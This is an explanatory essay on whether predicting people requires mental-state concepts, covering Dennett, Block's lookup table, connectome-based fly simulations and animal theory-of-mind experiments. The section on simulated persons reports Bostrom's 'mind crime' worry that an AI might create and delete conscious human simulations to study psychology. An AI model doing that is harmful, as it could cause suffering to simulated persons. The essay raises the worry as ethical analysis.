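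McGregor and Chrisley also describe how a scientist with only physical concepts might arrive at something like the concept of belief. She studies a blob that, in over 90% of trials, ends up under whichever of two chutes a ball falls from. She doesn't know how the blob works, but she can use its likely final position and its top speed to predict which side it will be on after three seconds. She is treating the blob as if it had a goal. If she also learns what can and cannot influence the blob, she can improve her predictions by asking which movement would bring it under the ball in an imagined world that may differ from the real one. That imagined world plays the role of a belief. However, she needs this method only because she doesn't know the blob's mechanism, whereas the Martians know ours.

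So Dennett's reply doesn't show that the Martians predict less well, since by hypothesis all their forecasts are right. They can even find out what would happen if the broker used different words, by running the calculation again. They would not know why all these runs end the same way, but that is a gap in their explanations. But if someone asks them whether the broker will order the shares, they have to decide which vibrations count as an order. Particle physics has no such category, so they need some concept of ordering to answer, even if they did the calculation without one.

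### Patterns and compression

*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) gives a more precise account of what the Martians miss. Data contain a pattern if some description of them is shorter than a list of every item. For example, a picture might have ten rows of 90 dots, in which ten black dots alternate with ten white ones. Listing all 900 dots takes 900 bits, where a bit is a single choice between black and white. The description "ten black, ten white, and so on, in ten rows" is much shorter.

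The pattern can survive some noise. If a program flips 1% of the dots, we can add a list of nine exceptions. Ten bits are enough to number any of the 900 dots, so the list costs about 90 bits. If the program flips each dot with a probability of 25%, the exceptions cost more, but the best code still beats the full list:

900 × (−0.25 log₂ 0.25 − 0.75 log₂ 0.75) ≈ 730 bits

If the program flips each dot with a probability of 50%, no code beats 900 bits on average, and the pattern is gone.

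Two people can find different real patterns in the same data. In Dennett's example, Jones and Brown can both make money by betting on the next dot in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern with many exceptions, while Brown uses a complicated one that also predicts some of those exceptions. Brown makes fewer mistakes, but Jones calculates faster and can place more bets. Belief-desire psychology resembles Jones's pattern because it makes some errors but requires far less calculation.

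Dennett uses John Conway's Game of Life to show how much computation concepts can save. The game runs on a grid of cells, each on or off. At each step, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three turns on or stays on, and every other cell turns off or stays off. Exhaustive simulation works perfectly in this world, because the rule has no exceptions and nothing is hidden. Even so, people who study it soon start to talk about "gliders", groups of cells that travel across the grid, and "eaters", which destroy them. They can predict events in these terms without computing each cell, though a prediction may fail if stray debris breaks a glider.

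One could in principle build a computer out of such parts and program it to play chess. Dennett cites an estimate that a self-copying computer of this kind would take up about 10¹³ cells. Someone who knew that the pattern was playing chess could predict its next move by looking for a good one. Anyone else would have to follow a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand steps, which is around 10¹⁸ calculations.

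Mental-state concepts might likewise reduce the computation needed to predict people. But the compressibility of human behaviour doesn't single out these concepts, because a statistical program could find another short description of it in terms that nobody has named.

### A table of every response

Exhaustive prediction could also work without calculation if someone stored every response in advance. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Block describes such a machine taking the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He offers it as a counterexample to the idea that anything able to converse sensibly is intelligent.

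Block imagines programmers who list every conversation that people could type in an hour and keep those in which the machine's half makes sense. To keep the machine's answers consistent, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. Each time the judge types a sentence, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with everything typed so far and types the next line. The machine would converse as well as Aunt Bertha, but Block says that it "has the intelligence of a toaster".

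Block thinks a table could control everything a person does, not just conversation, because only finitely many distinguishable inputs can reach the senses in a given time. A perfect table for Anna would predict her behavior exactly without using the concept of belief or any other concept.

The difficulty is the size of the table. Suppose that the judge's messages are 500 characters long and use 100 different symbols. The number of possible messages is

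100⁵⁰⁰ = (10²)⁵⁰⁰ = 10¹⁰⁰⁰

and the table needs an entry for each of them just to cover the first turn. For comparison, the computer scientist McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, puts the volume of the observable universe at about 2 × 10¹⁸⁵ cubic Planck lengths, a unit far smaller than any particle. McDermott tries to shrink the table by allowing only messages that consist mostly of common words. That still leaves about 10³⁶⁷ messages per turn, and (10³⁶⁷)⁵⁰, or 10¹⁸³⁵⁰, sequences of messages over 50 turns. (McDermott gives 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰, but the difference hardly matters here.) Vision is no easier. If an agent's eyes delivered one picture of 100 black or white dots every second, a table for ten seconds would need 2¹⁰⁰⁰ entries, or about 10³⁰¹.

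The table is so large because it can't recombine anything. Suppose the judge says "My name is Pradeep" and later asks the machine what his name is. The table needs a separate set of entries for every possible name, while an ordinary program stores the name once and inserts it wherever it's needed. This is a simple form of recombination and also compression in Dennett's sense.

Block answers the objection that his lookup table would be too large by saying that the machine only has to be logically possible. That is enough to refute the claim that prediction logically requires recombinable concepts. But a table small enough to fit in our universe couldn't predict people in this way.

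### Where the table's contents come from

Hanoch Ben-Yami objects that Block's machine lacks intelligence because of how it uses language, not because of its inner workings. If so, the example gives us no reason to look inside a machine before we call it intelligent. Block considers a different problem: a table finished last year contains no opinions about this week's news, which might expose the machine. He replies that a system can be intelligent without knowing about current events, and that the programmers could imitate a Robinson Crusoe.

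McDermott raises the opposite objection, that the table might be intelligent. Suppose a program accurately models Aunt Bertha's mind. It reads a message, works out a reply from what it knows, updates its knowledge and reads the next message. Programmers often speed up a loop like this by writing out its repetitions one after another. Because the test lasts only an hour, the numbers of repetitions and possible messages are finite, so one could turn the whole program into instructions of the form "if the messages so far are these, give this reply". The result would be Block's table. No step in this conversion changes the program's behaviour, and McDermott sees no point at which a mind would disappear.

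This argument assumes that a computer model of a mind is possible. It also relies on the absence of a sharp boundary, which doesn't prove that the first and last programs are alike, since a man can go bald one hair at a time. But McDermott's argument suggests a way to fill in the table, and there are few others. Records of Anna's life could supply only the entries for situations she has been in, which are a tiny fraction of the table. If people write the entries by imagining what she would do, the table stores the results of mental simulation or belief-desire reasoning. If a program writes them, the program has already made the predictions. McDermott's only other suggestion is that the table might come into existence by chance. So a lookup table is a way to store predictions made by another method.

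### Measuring and calculating everything

Step-by-step simulation makes its own predictions, but it requires the starting state. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no method has yet recorded individual spikes, the brief electrical signals neurons use to communicate, from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at the same time. To map the connections between neurons, researchers have to preserve the brain chemically after death, cut it into extremely thin slices and photograph them, so a complete map of Anna's brain couldn't be used to predict what she will do on Saturday. The estimated cost of mapping has fallen from $16,500 per neuron for the first worm to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At that price, mapping the roughly 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion.

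Small errors in the measurements may also grow. Suppose that the error in a simulation doubles every second, and that the initial measurements are accurate to one part in a billion. The error reaches the size of the thing measured after about 30 seconds, because 2³⁰ is about a billion. In general, if errors double every *d* seconds and the initial error is a fraction ε, the simulation stays useful for about

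*d* × log₂(1/ε) seconds

so measurements a thousand times better would add only ten seconds. Nobody knows the right value of *d* for Anna.

Growing errors needn't ruin the forecast about the café, though. As Dennett notes, the patterns in human affairs persist despite many small physical disturbances. Mrs Gardner's caller will get home whether he slows down at one junction or another. A simulation with every particle in the wrong place might still put Anna in the café in nine runs out of ten. But then it gives a probability, as methods that use less computation do, and needs many runs to get it.

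The simulation also has to include much more than Anna. Whether she gets a text depends on her friend, so it has to include the friend's brain, as well as those of the café owner and the builders. McDermott suggests that a table for a robot's behaviour over one hour might have to cover every atom within a light-hour, a distance that reaches beyond Jupiter. Most of those atoms make no practical difference to Anna, but someone has to decide which ones to leave out. The simulation must also run faster than real time, because a prediction of Anna's next hour comes too late if it takes two hours to compute.

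Finally, the computer is part of the world it is simulating. Its memory can't hold a complete, uncompressed description of both its own state and Anna's, so any predictor that shares a world with its target must simplify something.

### The agent who does the opposite

There is also a logical limit, which would remain even with perfect measurements and a very fast computer. Suppose that a program *P* takes a complete description of any agent and its situation and always finishes with one of two answers, "comes" or "stays". Now build a contrary agent, *C*, that works as follows:

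1. *C* contains a copy of *P* and a complete description of itself.
2. *C* runs *P* on this description.
3. If the answer is "comes", *C* stays at home. If the answer is "stays", *C* comes.

If *P* predicts "comes", *C* stays, and if *P* predicts "stays", *C* comes. The prediction is wrong either way, so no program can correctly predict every agent.

This is called a diagonal argument because every program makes a mistake on the diagonal of a grid with a row for each program (*P*₁, *P*₂, *P*₃, ...) and a column for each agent (*C*₁, *C*₂, *C*₃, ...). Each agent defies the program with the same number. Alan Turing used a similar construction in 1936 to prove that no program can tell, for every program, whether that program will ever stop.

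The argument doesn't require free will or chance. *C* is deterministic, and a bystander who sees *P*'s answer can predict what *C* will do. But *C* needs enough time and memory to run *P*, so a predictor much more powerful than Anna can avoid the problem by keeping its forecast secret. If it tells her the forecast and she is determined to prove it wrong, she can do so without running the predictor.

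Giving a probability helps only in some cases. Let *g*(*p*) be the chance that Anna comes after hearing a forecast of *p*. The forecast is accurate only if *g*(*p*) = *p*. If she always comes when *p* is below 0.5 and always stays away otherwise, no forecast is accurate. If she is less stubborn, so that *g*(*p*) = 1 − *p*, a forecast of 0.5 is accurate but no more useful than tossing a coin. Populations can react to forecasts too. These limits apply to every method of prediction, so they give belief-desire reasoning no advantage over simulation.

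### Simulating a fly from its wiring

Some of the most detailed attempts at exhaustive simulation are of the fruit fly. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, 2026) describes a network of 172,433 simulated neurons placed in a simulated body. The researchers built the network from a connectome, a map of the connections between neurons, that covers the brain and nerve cord of one female fly. They took the network's settings from an earlier model and did not train it. One hand-written rule converts smells and approaching objects into activity in the sensory neurons, and a second converts the network's activity into steps and turns.

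Twenty simulated flies with the same wiring but different random inputs searched for 32 odour sources in nine walled arenas. The researchers repeated the test with altered wiring.

| Condition | Odour sources reached |
|---|---|
| Original wiring | 95% |
| Same number of connections per neuron, shuffled partners | 18% |
| Mushroom body removed | 11% |
| Random walk at the same speed | 7% |

The mushroom body is a part of the fly's brain involved in smell and learning. Sensory feedback also mattered. When the researchers turned a fly by 30 degrees at the start and replayed its earlier leg commands, the fly reached only 2% of the sources.

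The original wiring clearly helps, but it doesn't steer the fly by itself. A hand-written rule compares the smell on the left and right, and the network supplies one number that determines whether the fly turns towards the smell or away from it, and how strongly. In another arena, with the mushroom body removed and this number fixed, all 20 flies reached all three sources. For this task, a single constant had replaced 4,608 simulated neurons, which is a large compression of the kind Dennett describes.

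Minnick and colleagues also tested 15 pathways whose effects biologists already know from living flies, and seven met criteria they had written down in advance. For example, stimulating the sugar sensors activated a neuron that extends the mouthparts, and neurons that detect approaching objects activated the one that triggers an escape jump. But this escape neuron did not activate the motor neuron for the jump. In living flies the two also have a direct electrical link, which the map doesn't record.

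Learning showed a similar gap. After training with a punishment signal, none of the 20 flies went to a smell that all of them had previously approached. But flies that received the signal without the smell also learned to avoid the smell. The network learned the association properly only after the researchers reduced the strength of one class of connections to 15%.

Other models make predictions that biologists can test in the lab. The earlier model from which Minnick and colleagues took their settings predicted which neurons drive feeding and grooming, and experiments confirmed most of its predictions. *Searching for Links Between Brain and Behavior in the Fruit Fly* (John, 2026) describes a model that identified ten types of neuron likely to coordinate antenna cleaning. These are useful causal models of what happens when someone activates or silences a neuron, but predicting what a particular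 fly will do next is a different task. A fly whose neurons have been mapped is also no longer available for testing.

Training can produce more natural movement, but it makes the wiring's contribution harder to judge. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Neural Networks Enable Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Drosophila* presents a network based on the fly's connectome that makes a simulated fly start walking, go straight and turn. Minnick and colleagues cite another project in which a simulated fly walked normally with a worm's wiring, because the researchers had trained the link between the network and the body.

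According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the startup Eon Systems claims to have built a complete emulation of a fly's brain, with over 125,000 neurons, that produces several behaviours in a virtual body. Under the definition Zanichelli and colleagues use, an emulation must also reproduce the brain's internal activity, and realistic movement alone doesn't show that it does.

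A human brain has about 500,000 times as many neurons as the network that Minnick and colleagues built, which is one obstacle to simulating it. Another is that researchers still can't reliably infer what neurons do from how they are connected. Even in the worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, signals travel differently from what researchers would expect from the map of its connections.

### Whether a simulated person can be harmed

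If exhaustive simulation ever worked for people, it might be morally wrong, because a simulation detailed enough to predict Anna in every situation might be a person who can suffer. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this risk "mind crime" in *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom worries that an AI might create huge numbers of conscious simulations to study human psychology, and destroy them when it had learned enough. Yudkowsky had raised a similar worry in a 2008 essay, "Nonperson Predicates".

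Comparing the three versions of the café story would mean creating three Annas and deleting them afterwards. The possible harm is clearer if someone wants to know how Anna would react to her brother's death. The simulation would have to include her learning of it, and if small errors made the results vary, it might have to be run a thousand times.

Block and McDermott differ on whether an exact simulation of a person would have a mind. Block thinks that a computer which calculated the path of every particle in your body would behave exactly as you do without being intelligent. McDermott is more willing to attribute beliefs to an accurate model of a person, but leaves open whether it would have conscious experiences. In a footnote, he asks whether it is ethical to run such a model for an hour, reset it, run it a few more times and then throw it away.

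Yudkowsky proposes a precaution that doesn't require an exact definition of a person. An AI would run a model only if the model passed a test that rejects every program that is a person, even if it also rejects many harmless ones. The inverse-planning model of Anna, with its three utilities and one probability, should pass easily, while a complete simulation of her brain should fail.

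## Whether rules about visible behaviour can replace mental-state concepts

Nobody can yet compute a person's brain states in advance, so a predictor that doesn't use the concept of belief has to rely on rules about observable behaviour, like those in the café story. Researchers disagree about how much such rules can predict, and they have mostly studied the question in chimpanzees, ravens and babies, who can't explain how they reached a prediction.

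### The logical problem

In 1978 the psychologists David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind. In *Chimpanzee minds*, Povinelli and Vonk (2003) argue that the experiments of the next 25 years could not have answered the question. They accept that chimpanzees do more than link stimuli to responses. A chimpanzee that has often seen others purse their lips and bristle can form the general category "threat display" and expect a charge to follow. Povinelli and Vonk doubt only that it also thinks about the other animal's state of mind.

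Suppose a chimpanzee expects a rival to take some food because it thinks the rival has seen it. The difficulty, now known as the logical problem, arises in four steps:

1. Nobody can observe seeing directly, so the chimpanzee must start from a visible cue, such as the rival facing the food with nothing in between.
2. To use this cue, the chimpanzee must be able to recognise it in many different situations.
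3. A behaviour rule that goes straight from the cue to the act, "rivals go after food they have faced", gives the same prediction.
4. The chimpanzee's success therefore doesn't show that it thought about seeing.

The argument also covers the false-belief task. *Animal mindreading* (Heyes, 2014) quotes a rule that Josef Perner, who helped design the task, wrote out in 2010. The rule is roughly that someone who watches an object go into one place, but doesn't watch when it moves to another, will look for it in the first place. A child who followed this rule would correctly say that the puppet will look in the drawer, even without the concept of belief.

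Povinelli and Vonk also suggest why chimpanzees seem so much like mindreaders. The common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees may have been able to sort behaviour into categories, and humans may later have evolved a second system that describes the same behaviour in mental terms. People would then attribute schemes and suspicions to chimpanzees whether or not chimpanzees attribute them to one another. Povinelli and Vonk offer this only as a possibility, but it is a good reason not to rely on an observer's impressions.

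### Chimpanzees competing for food

Brian Hare, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello published the best-known experiments in 2001. A subordinate chimpanzee and a dominant one waited on opposite sides of an enclosure with two barriers. An experimenter put food on the subordinate's side of one barrier. The subordinate always saw this, but the dominant saw it only if its door was open. Then both animals entered, the subordinate first.

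Subordinates went for the food more often when the dominant's door had been shut, and also when the dominant had seen where the food was first placed but not its move to the other barrier. In a further experiment, they got the food more often when the dominant that entered was not the one that had watched.

Povinelli and Vonk can restate each result as a rule about behaviour. For example, Joe will probably go after the food if he was present and facing it, and Mary probably won't if she was absent.

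Heyes adds that a dominant animal that knows where the food is may head for it faster, so the subordinate may be reacting only to the dominant's approach. Povinelli's laboratory also had trouble reproducing the findings. However, *Vicarious representation* reports a successful replication, with sufficient controls, of a version in which both animals could see one piece of food and only the subordinate could see another. The subordinate strongly preferred the piece that only it could see. The effect therefore seems real, although it doesn't solve the logical problem.

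An older experiment shows how a newly learned rule can look like insight. In 1990 Povinelli and two colleagues trained chimpanzees to choose between cups that two people pointed at. One person had been in the room when the food went into a cup, and the other had come in afterwards and was guessing. Two chimpanzees learned to follow the person who had been there. In the next stage both people stayed in the room, but the guesser had a bag over his head. Over 30 trials the chimpanzees again preferred the person who knew, which suggested they understood that the bag blocked the guesser's view. But a later analysis found that they had chosen at random in the first five trials. They had apparently learned during the test not to follow the person with a bag over his head.

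Call and Tomasello (2008) reviewed many experiments and concluded that chimpanzees understand others' goals, perceptions and knowledge, but that there was no evidence that they understand false beliefs. They reply to Povinelli that a behaviour rule can almost always explain one experiment, but that a series of experiments, each with a new problem for the animal, is harder to explain with such rules.

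### One variable or many rules

Whiten (2011), in *When does smart behaviour-reading become mind-reading?*, argues that a behaviour-reader becomes a mindreader when it uses a mental state as an intervening variable, an unobserved state that links many causes to many effects. Heyes illustrates this with thirst. Going without water, eating dry food and receiving a saline injection each make a rat press a lever for water, drink more and tolerate a bitter taste. A psychologist could learn each connection separately, or suppose that the three causes produce thirst, which produces the three effects.

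A concept of knowing reduces the number of connections needed, and the reduction grows with the number of causes and effects. Suppose five cues show that a rival knows where some food is, and a chimpanzee has four ways of adjusting its behaviour to a rival that knows. Connecting each cue directly to each behaviour takes 5 × 4, or 20, connections. Connecting each cue to "the rival knows", and "the rival knows" to each behaviour, takes 5 + 4, or nine. A sixth cue would add four connections in the first case and one in the second.

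The two models can also make different predictions. In a simple version, each link has a strength, and a cue's effect on a behaviour is the product of the two links between them:

effect of cue *i* on behaviour *j* = *aᵢ* × *bⱼ*

The 20 effects are then no longer independent. If seeing a rival hide food deters the chimpanzee from approaching twice as much as seeing the rival glance at the hiding place, it must also suppress the chimpanzee's food calls twice as much. With 20 separate rules, the effects could have any pattern of strengths.

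This makes Whiten's proposal more useful than a preference for tidiness. *Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors* calls it the closest thing to a criterion that both sides might accept. A natural test is to show the animal a new cue and see whether it responds as it does to the familiar ones.

Heyes doubts that passing such a test would be enough. In her example, a chimpanzee called Arthur has learned to hold back from food if a dominant rival hid it or watched someone hide it. Now he sees the rival watching a third animal glance repeatedly at the hiding place. Arthur holds back again, although he has never lost food after a scene like this. He might have inferred that the rival knows where the food is, but the glancing might also look similar to the hiding. Or the new scene might remind him of a hiding scene, because animals that hide food tend to glance at it, and trigger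 the old rule through the kind of indirect association that rats form.

*Snipping or Editing?* explains that both sides also appeal to parsimony, the preference for simpler explanations. Defenders of chimpanzee mindreading say that it unifies many behaviours that would otherwise need separate rules. Povinelli and Vonk reply that a mindreader needs categories of behaviour anyway, so we can remove the mental state from the explanation without losing anything. Both are right about what they count, because mindreading needs fewer connections but an extra kind of representation.

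Hayley Clatterbuck proposes asking which model is simpler for the chimpanzee to use, rather than which theory is simpler for us. The Brains Blog's *Symposium on Hayley Clatterbuck* (2015) describes this as a reply to the logical problem, because it reveals an advantage of mindreading for the animal. A model with many adjustable connections can fit chance patterns in past cases, as Dawes found with fitted weights, so a chimpanzee with little experience might predict better with nine connections than with 20. But in *Using causal models to think about mindreading*, Clatterbuck acknowledges that this reasoning explains why intervening variables are useful, but not how to test for them.

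Even a successful test would not show whether the middle variable stands for "the rival knows" or for something like "the rival has had a clear line to the food". Both need nine links, so counting links can't tell them apart.

### The goggles test

In *Theory of mind in nonhuman primates*, Heyes (1998) proposed an experiment that removes the familiar visible cues. Povinelli and Vonk adapted it for chimpanzees. A chimpanzee first plays with two buckets. When she puts the red one over her head, everything goes dark, but she can see through the blue one. She then sees people wearing the buckets for the first time, one wearing each bucket, and can beg for food from either person.

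Bucket colour isn't naturally connected to how people behave, and she has never watched anyone wearing either bucket, so she can't have learned a rule about how people in blue buckets act. If she begs from the person in the blue bucket, she has probably used her own experience to work out who can see her.

Several researchers have described ways to pass Povinelli and Vonk's test without using mental-state concepts. Robert Lurz and Perner suggest that the chimpanzee learns only that the blue bucket is transparent, and then applies an old rule about people with nothing opaque in front of their eyes. Hutto's *Basic social cognition without mindreading* (2017) discusses the possibility that someone who has worn a blindfold remembers how it changed their own behaviour and expects others wearing one to behave the same way. Andrews, in *Chimpanzee Theory of Mind*, argues that the test is open to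 Povinelli and Vonk's own criticism, and suggests studying whether chimpanzees look for explanations when someone behaves oddly.

Heyes replies that these alternatives are possible but lack independent evidence. For example, no experiment shows that animals have a concept of transparency that doesn't involve seeing. On this view, it would be unreasonable to demand that one experiment exclude every imaginable explanation, since no science meets that standard.

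The test also can't distinguish use of the concept of seeing from mental simulation. On Gordon's account, the chimpanzee could imagine being the person in the red bucket, find everything dark and expect no food from that person, without having a concept of seeing.

Infants have done well on versions of the test. In 2008, Andrew Meltzoff and Rechele Brooks gave some babies ordinary blindfolds to play with and gave others blindfolds they could see through. Babies used to the see-through kind were more likely to follow the gaze of a blindfolded adult. Three years later, Atsushi Senju and colleagues found that 18-month-olds expected a blindfolded actor not to see an object being removed only if the blindfolds they had worn themselves were opaque.

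The results for animals are more mixed. Vonk and Povinelli found no sign of mindreading in a pilot study, but it had only two or three chimpanzees and at most 24 trials for each. In 2019 Fumihiro Kano, Christopher Krupenye and colleagues let great apes experience a barrier that was either opaque or see-through up close. The apes then watched a film in which an actor went behind such a barrier while an object moved. Only the apes that knew the barrier as opaque tended to look in advance at the place where the actor had last seen the object.

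The raven study used a peephole instead. Ravens that had looked through it themselves protected their hidden food if they heard another raven while the peephole was open, but not while it was closed. They couldn't see the other raven, so they couldn't have used its gaze or posture as a cue. Together with the ape study, this is good evidence that some animals extend their own experience of seeing to others, though it doesn't show whether they do so by simulation or with a concept.

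### False beliefs in apes and infants

Krupenye, Kano and colleagues reported evidence that apes understand false beliefs, eight years after Call and Tomasello had found none. They showed chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans films in which a person in an ape costume hid from a man, or hid an object from him, in one of two places. While the man was away, the costumed person moved to the other place and then left the scene, or moved the object there and then took it away. An eye tracker recorded where the apes looked as the man came back to search.

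In the first experiment, 30 apes looked at one of the two places before the man reached it, and 20 of them looked first at the place where he would wrongly expect to find his target. In the second, 17 of 22 did so. If the apes had looked at random, splits at least this uneven would occur about 10% of the time in the first experiment and less than 2% of the time in the second. When the researchers later replaced the characters with moving shapes, the apes no longer showed the preference. This counts against the idea that movement and colour alone drew their eyes, but Perner's rule about where people last saw an object still predicts the result.

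The ape experiments borrowed their method from research on infants, where problems with it have since emerged. In 2005, Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon reported that 15-month-olds looked longer, as if surprised, when someone's search did not match her false belief. Two years later, Victoria Southgate and colleagues found that 17 of 20 two-year-olds looked first at the window through which an actor with a false belief would reach. Both results suggested that children understand false beliefs long before they can answer questions about the puppet and the chocolate.

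Dora Kampis and colleagues, including two of the original researchers, repeated the second study with 160 two-year-olds in 2021 and found no such effect. Only about half of the children looked at the correct window even when the actor's belief was true. The film evidently did not lead them to predict anything, so the result does not show that toddlers lack the concept of belief, but the original study is no longer good evidence that they have it. Louisa Kulke and colleagues had already tried to replicate four well-known tests based on anticipatory looking. Only one replicated reliably, and it failed to replicate when they removed confounding factors.

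ManyBabies, a network of laboratories that run the same infant experiments, responded by designing a simpler test of whether toddlers look differently when someone knows where an object is than when they don't. This is a sensible place to start, but it tests whether toddlers understand ignorance, and someone can be ignorant without having a false belief.

### Submentalizing and minimal theory of mind

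Heyes thinks participants in the debate are wrong to treat behaviour rules as the only alternative to mindreading. Most of these rules, including Perner's, come from common sense rather than research on how minds work. She proposes looking at "submentalizing", in which general processes of attention, memory and learning produce behaviour that looks like mindreading. These processes work the same way for people and objects.

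For example, adults in one experiment counted dots on the walls of a pictured room. Dana Samson and colleagues found that they were slower and less accurate when a human figure in the room faced only some of the dots, as though they couldn't help registering what the figure saw. Heyes and her colleagues replaced the figure with an arrow and found an equally strong effect. An arrow sees nothing, so the figure probably just drew attention to one side. Borg (2018) points out in *On Deflationary Accounts of Human Action Understanding* that nobody in this task was predicting what the figure would do, so people might still use mindreading when they predict behaviour.

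Submentalizing may also explain the results of an earlier raven experiment by Thomas Bugnyar. Ravens watched an experimenter hide cheese in two places, each in view of a different competitor. When they later met one competitor, they went first to the cheese that competitor had seen. They did not do this if a curtain had blocked the competitor's view, even though the ravens could still see the competitor through a window in the curtain. Bugnyar concluded that ravens take lines of sight into account.

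Heyes suggests that the competitor's appearance may instead have reminded the ravens of where the cheese was. Memories are easier to recall in surroundings like those in which they formed, and the curtain made the competitor look different. She proposes keeping the curtain but putting the cheese where the curtain doesn't block the competitor's view of it. Ravens that track lines of sight should then succeed, and ravens that rely on this kind of memory should fail.

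Stephen Butterfill and Ian Apperly offer a different middle position, a minimal theory of mind. Someone who has it understands four things:

1. Some movements have goals.
2. An agent "encounters" an object when it is in the agent's field, which depends on distance, light, posture and obstacles.
3. An agent "registers" an object at the place where the agent last encountered it.
4. An agent looking for the object will act as if it is at that place.

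Registration is like belief in that it can be wrong and it affects every act directed at the object. A child with only this theory could predict that the puppet will look in the drawer. Butterfill and Apperly compare this to an animal avoiding poison by its smell without knowing any chemistry.

But registration is a relation between an agent, an object and a place, so it can't represent everything an agent might believe. In the food-truck study by Baker and colleagues, the student thought the Mexican truck might be behind the building but had not encountered it there, so he had no registration of it. Registration can't represent Anna's belief in version B either. She learns from the text that the café is closed, but this doesn't change where she last encountered it, so the minimal theory would predict that she comes in all three versions.

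These failures make the minimal theory testable, because a creature that uses it should fail in the same cases. Heyes considers the theory the most promising account of what animals might do. But she notes that one could rewrite its four principles as behaviour rules, since facing, distance and last encounter are all observable. If that is right, the minimal theory shows that a small, well-organised set of rules can handle some false beliefs, but the logical problem still applies to it.

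### Borg's case against behaviour reading in humans

Some philosophers think that adults, too, mostly predict one another from visible behaviour. Borg calls this view smart behaviour reading and argues that it is incomplete, because people need mental-state concepts to learn and apply rules about visible behaviour.

If a man who hasn't eaten for hours leaves the food in front of him, this might be evidence against the rule that hungry people eat, or for the rule that they don't eat food they dislike. Borg argues that a learner has to consider whether the man likes the food to know which rule the evidence bears on. Similarly, people run from what they take to be a threat, whether or not it is one. Even a tennis player who predicts the direction of a serve from tiny movements has to assume that her opponent means to play tennis and isn't trying to hit her.

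A defender of rules could reply that "he has left this dish before" is observable and would do almost as well as "he dislikes it". This works for one man and one dish, but another of Borg's examples is harder to handle with rules. Karthik, sweating after the gym, is filling a glass with water. A simple rule predicts that he will drink it, but Borg predicts that he will carry it to the sugar, because last night he watched a programme claiming that sugared water is best after exercise. No record of Karthik's past behaviour with glasses would help to predict this. A rule about television advice might, if it could be combined with facts about sugar, exercise and where the kitchen cupboard is, but it would then need much of the flexibility of a belief.

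Borg also questions Andrews's rule that people do what they say they will. Someone walking past a bakery asks, "Can we stop? I'm hungry." She hasn't said she will go in, and a listener who expects her to has worked out what she meant. According to the philosopher Paul Grice's influential theory, working this out requires thinking about the speaker's intentions. Andrews's example of the girl whose father announces a chase shows that some remarks are easier to use for prediction, but the bakery case is at least as typical of conversation.

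These examples make it very likely that human adults use mental-state concepts for some everyday predictions, but they don't prove that every predictor must use them. Borg's argument concerns categories that people can learn and use. A program with far more data might find other categories that separate the same cases.

### Minds without contents

Hutto agrees with mindreading theorists that social animals and infants respond to minds and not just to behaviour, but he denies that they attribute any mental states. He calls this way of responding to minds "mind minding". A baby may follow its mother's attention and adjust to it without representing her as believing or seeing anything in particular.

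He takes the first part of this view from Cameron Buckner, who argues that what a representation is about depends on what the creature needs it for. A frog's response is about flies, not the dark spots on its retina, because the frog eats flies. Similarly, a chimpanzee tracks a rival's line of gaze only because gaze usually goes with seeing. If its rivals were blind and explored the world with their hands, the direction of their eyes would be useless to it. Buckner concludes that the chimpanzee represents seeing, which would settle the logical problem without a new experiment.

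Hutto accepts that the chimpanzee tracks seeing, but he points out that an animal can track something without representing it as such, as the example of poison shows. The disagreement is about whether skill in responding to the world requires representations with content. Researchers disagree about this even when explaining how honeybees navigate.

Buckner's argument explains what an animal's inner state is about, but this is of limited use for prediction, because an animal following a given rule would make the same forecasts whether we describe the rule as tracking gaze or seeing. Hutto's proposal matters more, because the way of anticipating others it describes would need concepts only in the weakest, tracking sense, if at all. It would apply better to a mother and baby in the same room than to Anna's neighbour, who has to predict what she will do from a message he has only heard about.

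### What an experiment could decide

No experiment can rule out every behaviour rule, because someone can always write a new one that fits the results. One commentary in The Brains Blog's *Symposium on Butterfill and Apperly* treats this as a fatal flaw of the behaviour-reading view. It is certainly a flaw in rules that researchers make up after seeing the results, since adding such a rule is like adding another entry to Block's table and predicts nothing.

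Experiments can still test rules that researchers state in advance. Suppose a chimpanzee already responds to five cues in four ways, and learns from experience to approach food more slowly in response to a sixth cue, physically unlike the others. If it follows 20 separate rules, one for each pairing of cue and response, it has no reason to change its other three behaviours in response to the new cue, but if an intervening variable links the cues to the responses, it should change all of them at once. Heyes suggests a further control for the goggles test, in which half the animals would learn that a rival behind a see-through screen is the more likely one to find the food, and half would learn the reverse. If the animals understand how the screens affect a rival's view, the first group should learn faster.

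Positive results would show that the animal has a shared variable and extends it to new cues, but not that the variable represents seeing rather than an unblocked line to the eyes. A blind rival facing the food, for instance, has an unblocked line between the food and its eyes but cannot see the food. If the animal predicts this rival's behaviour incorrectly, its variable was too simple. If it predicts correctly, a defender of rules can add blindness to the list of visible conditions. A set of rules that passed every such test would share its variables across cues and recombine them in new situations, so it would meet the definition of a mental-state concept used here.

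The two hypotheses therefore differ in how simple they are and in how they extend to new cues, and both differences affect forecasts. If Anna's café starts announcing closures on a screen at the tram stop, a neighbour who thinks in terms of belief needs to know only whether she has read it. He can then predict that she will stay at home and that she will tell a friend who was going to meet her at the café. Someone with separate rules would have to learn each of these reactions separately by watching what tram passengers do.

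## How well models trained on human choices predict new choices

A model that learns rules from behaviour needs a great many examples, and psychologists have now recorded millions. Because these records come from experiments, researchers can compare what a model learns from them with psychologists' theories of the same choices, and then test both on new tasks.

### Choices between gambles

Some early tests used gambles. Offered either $3 for certain or an 80% chance of $4, many people take the $3, although the gamble is worth $3.20 on average. Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, is the best-known explanation of such choices. It includes an S-shaped curve on which each extra dollar counts for less as gains or losses grow.

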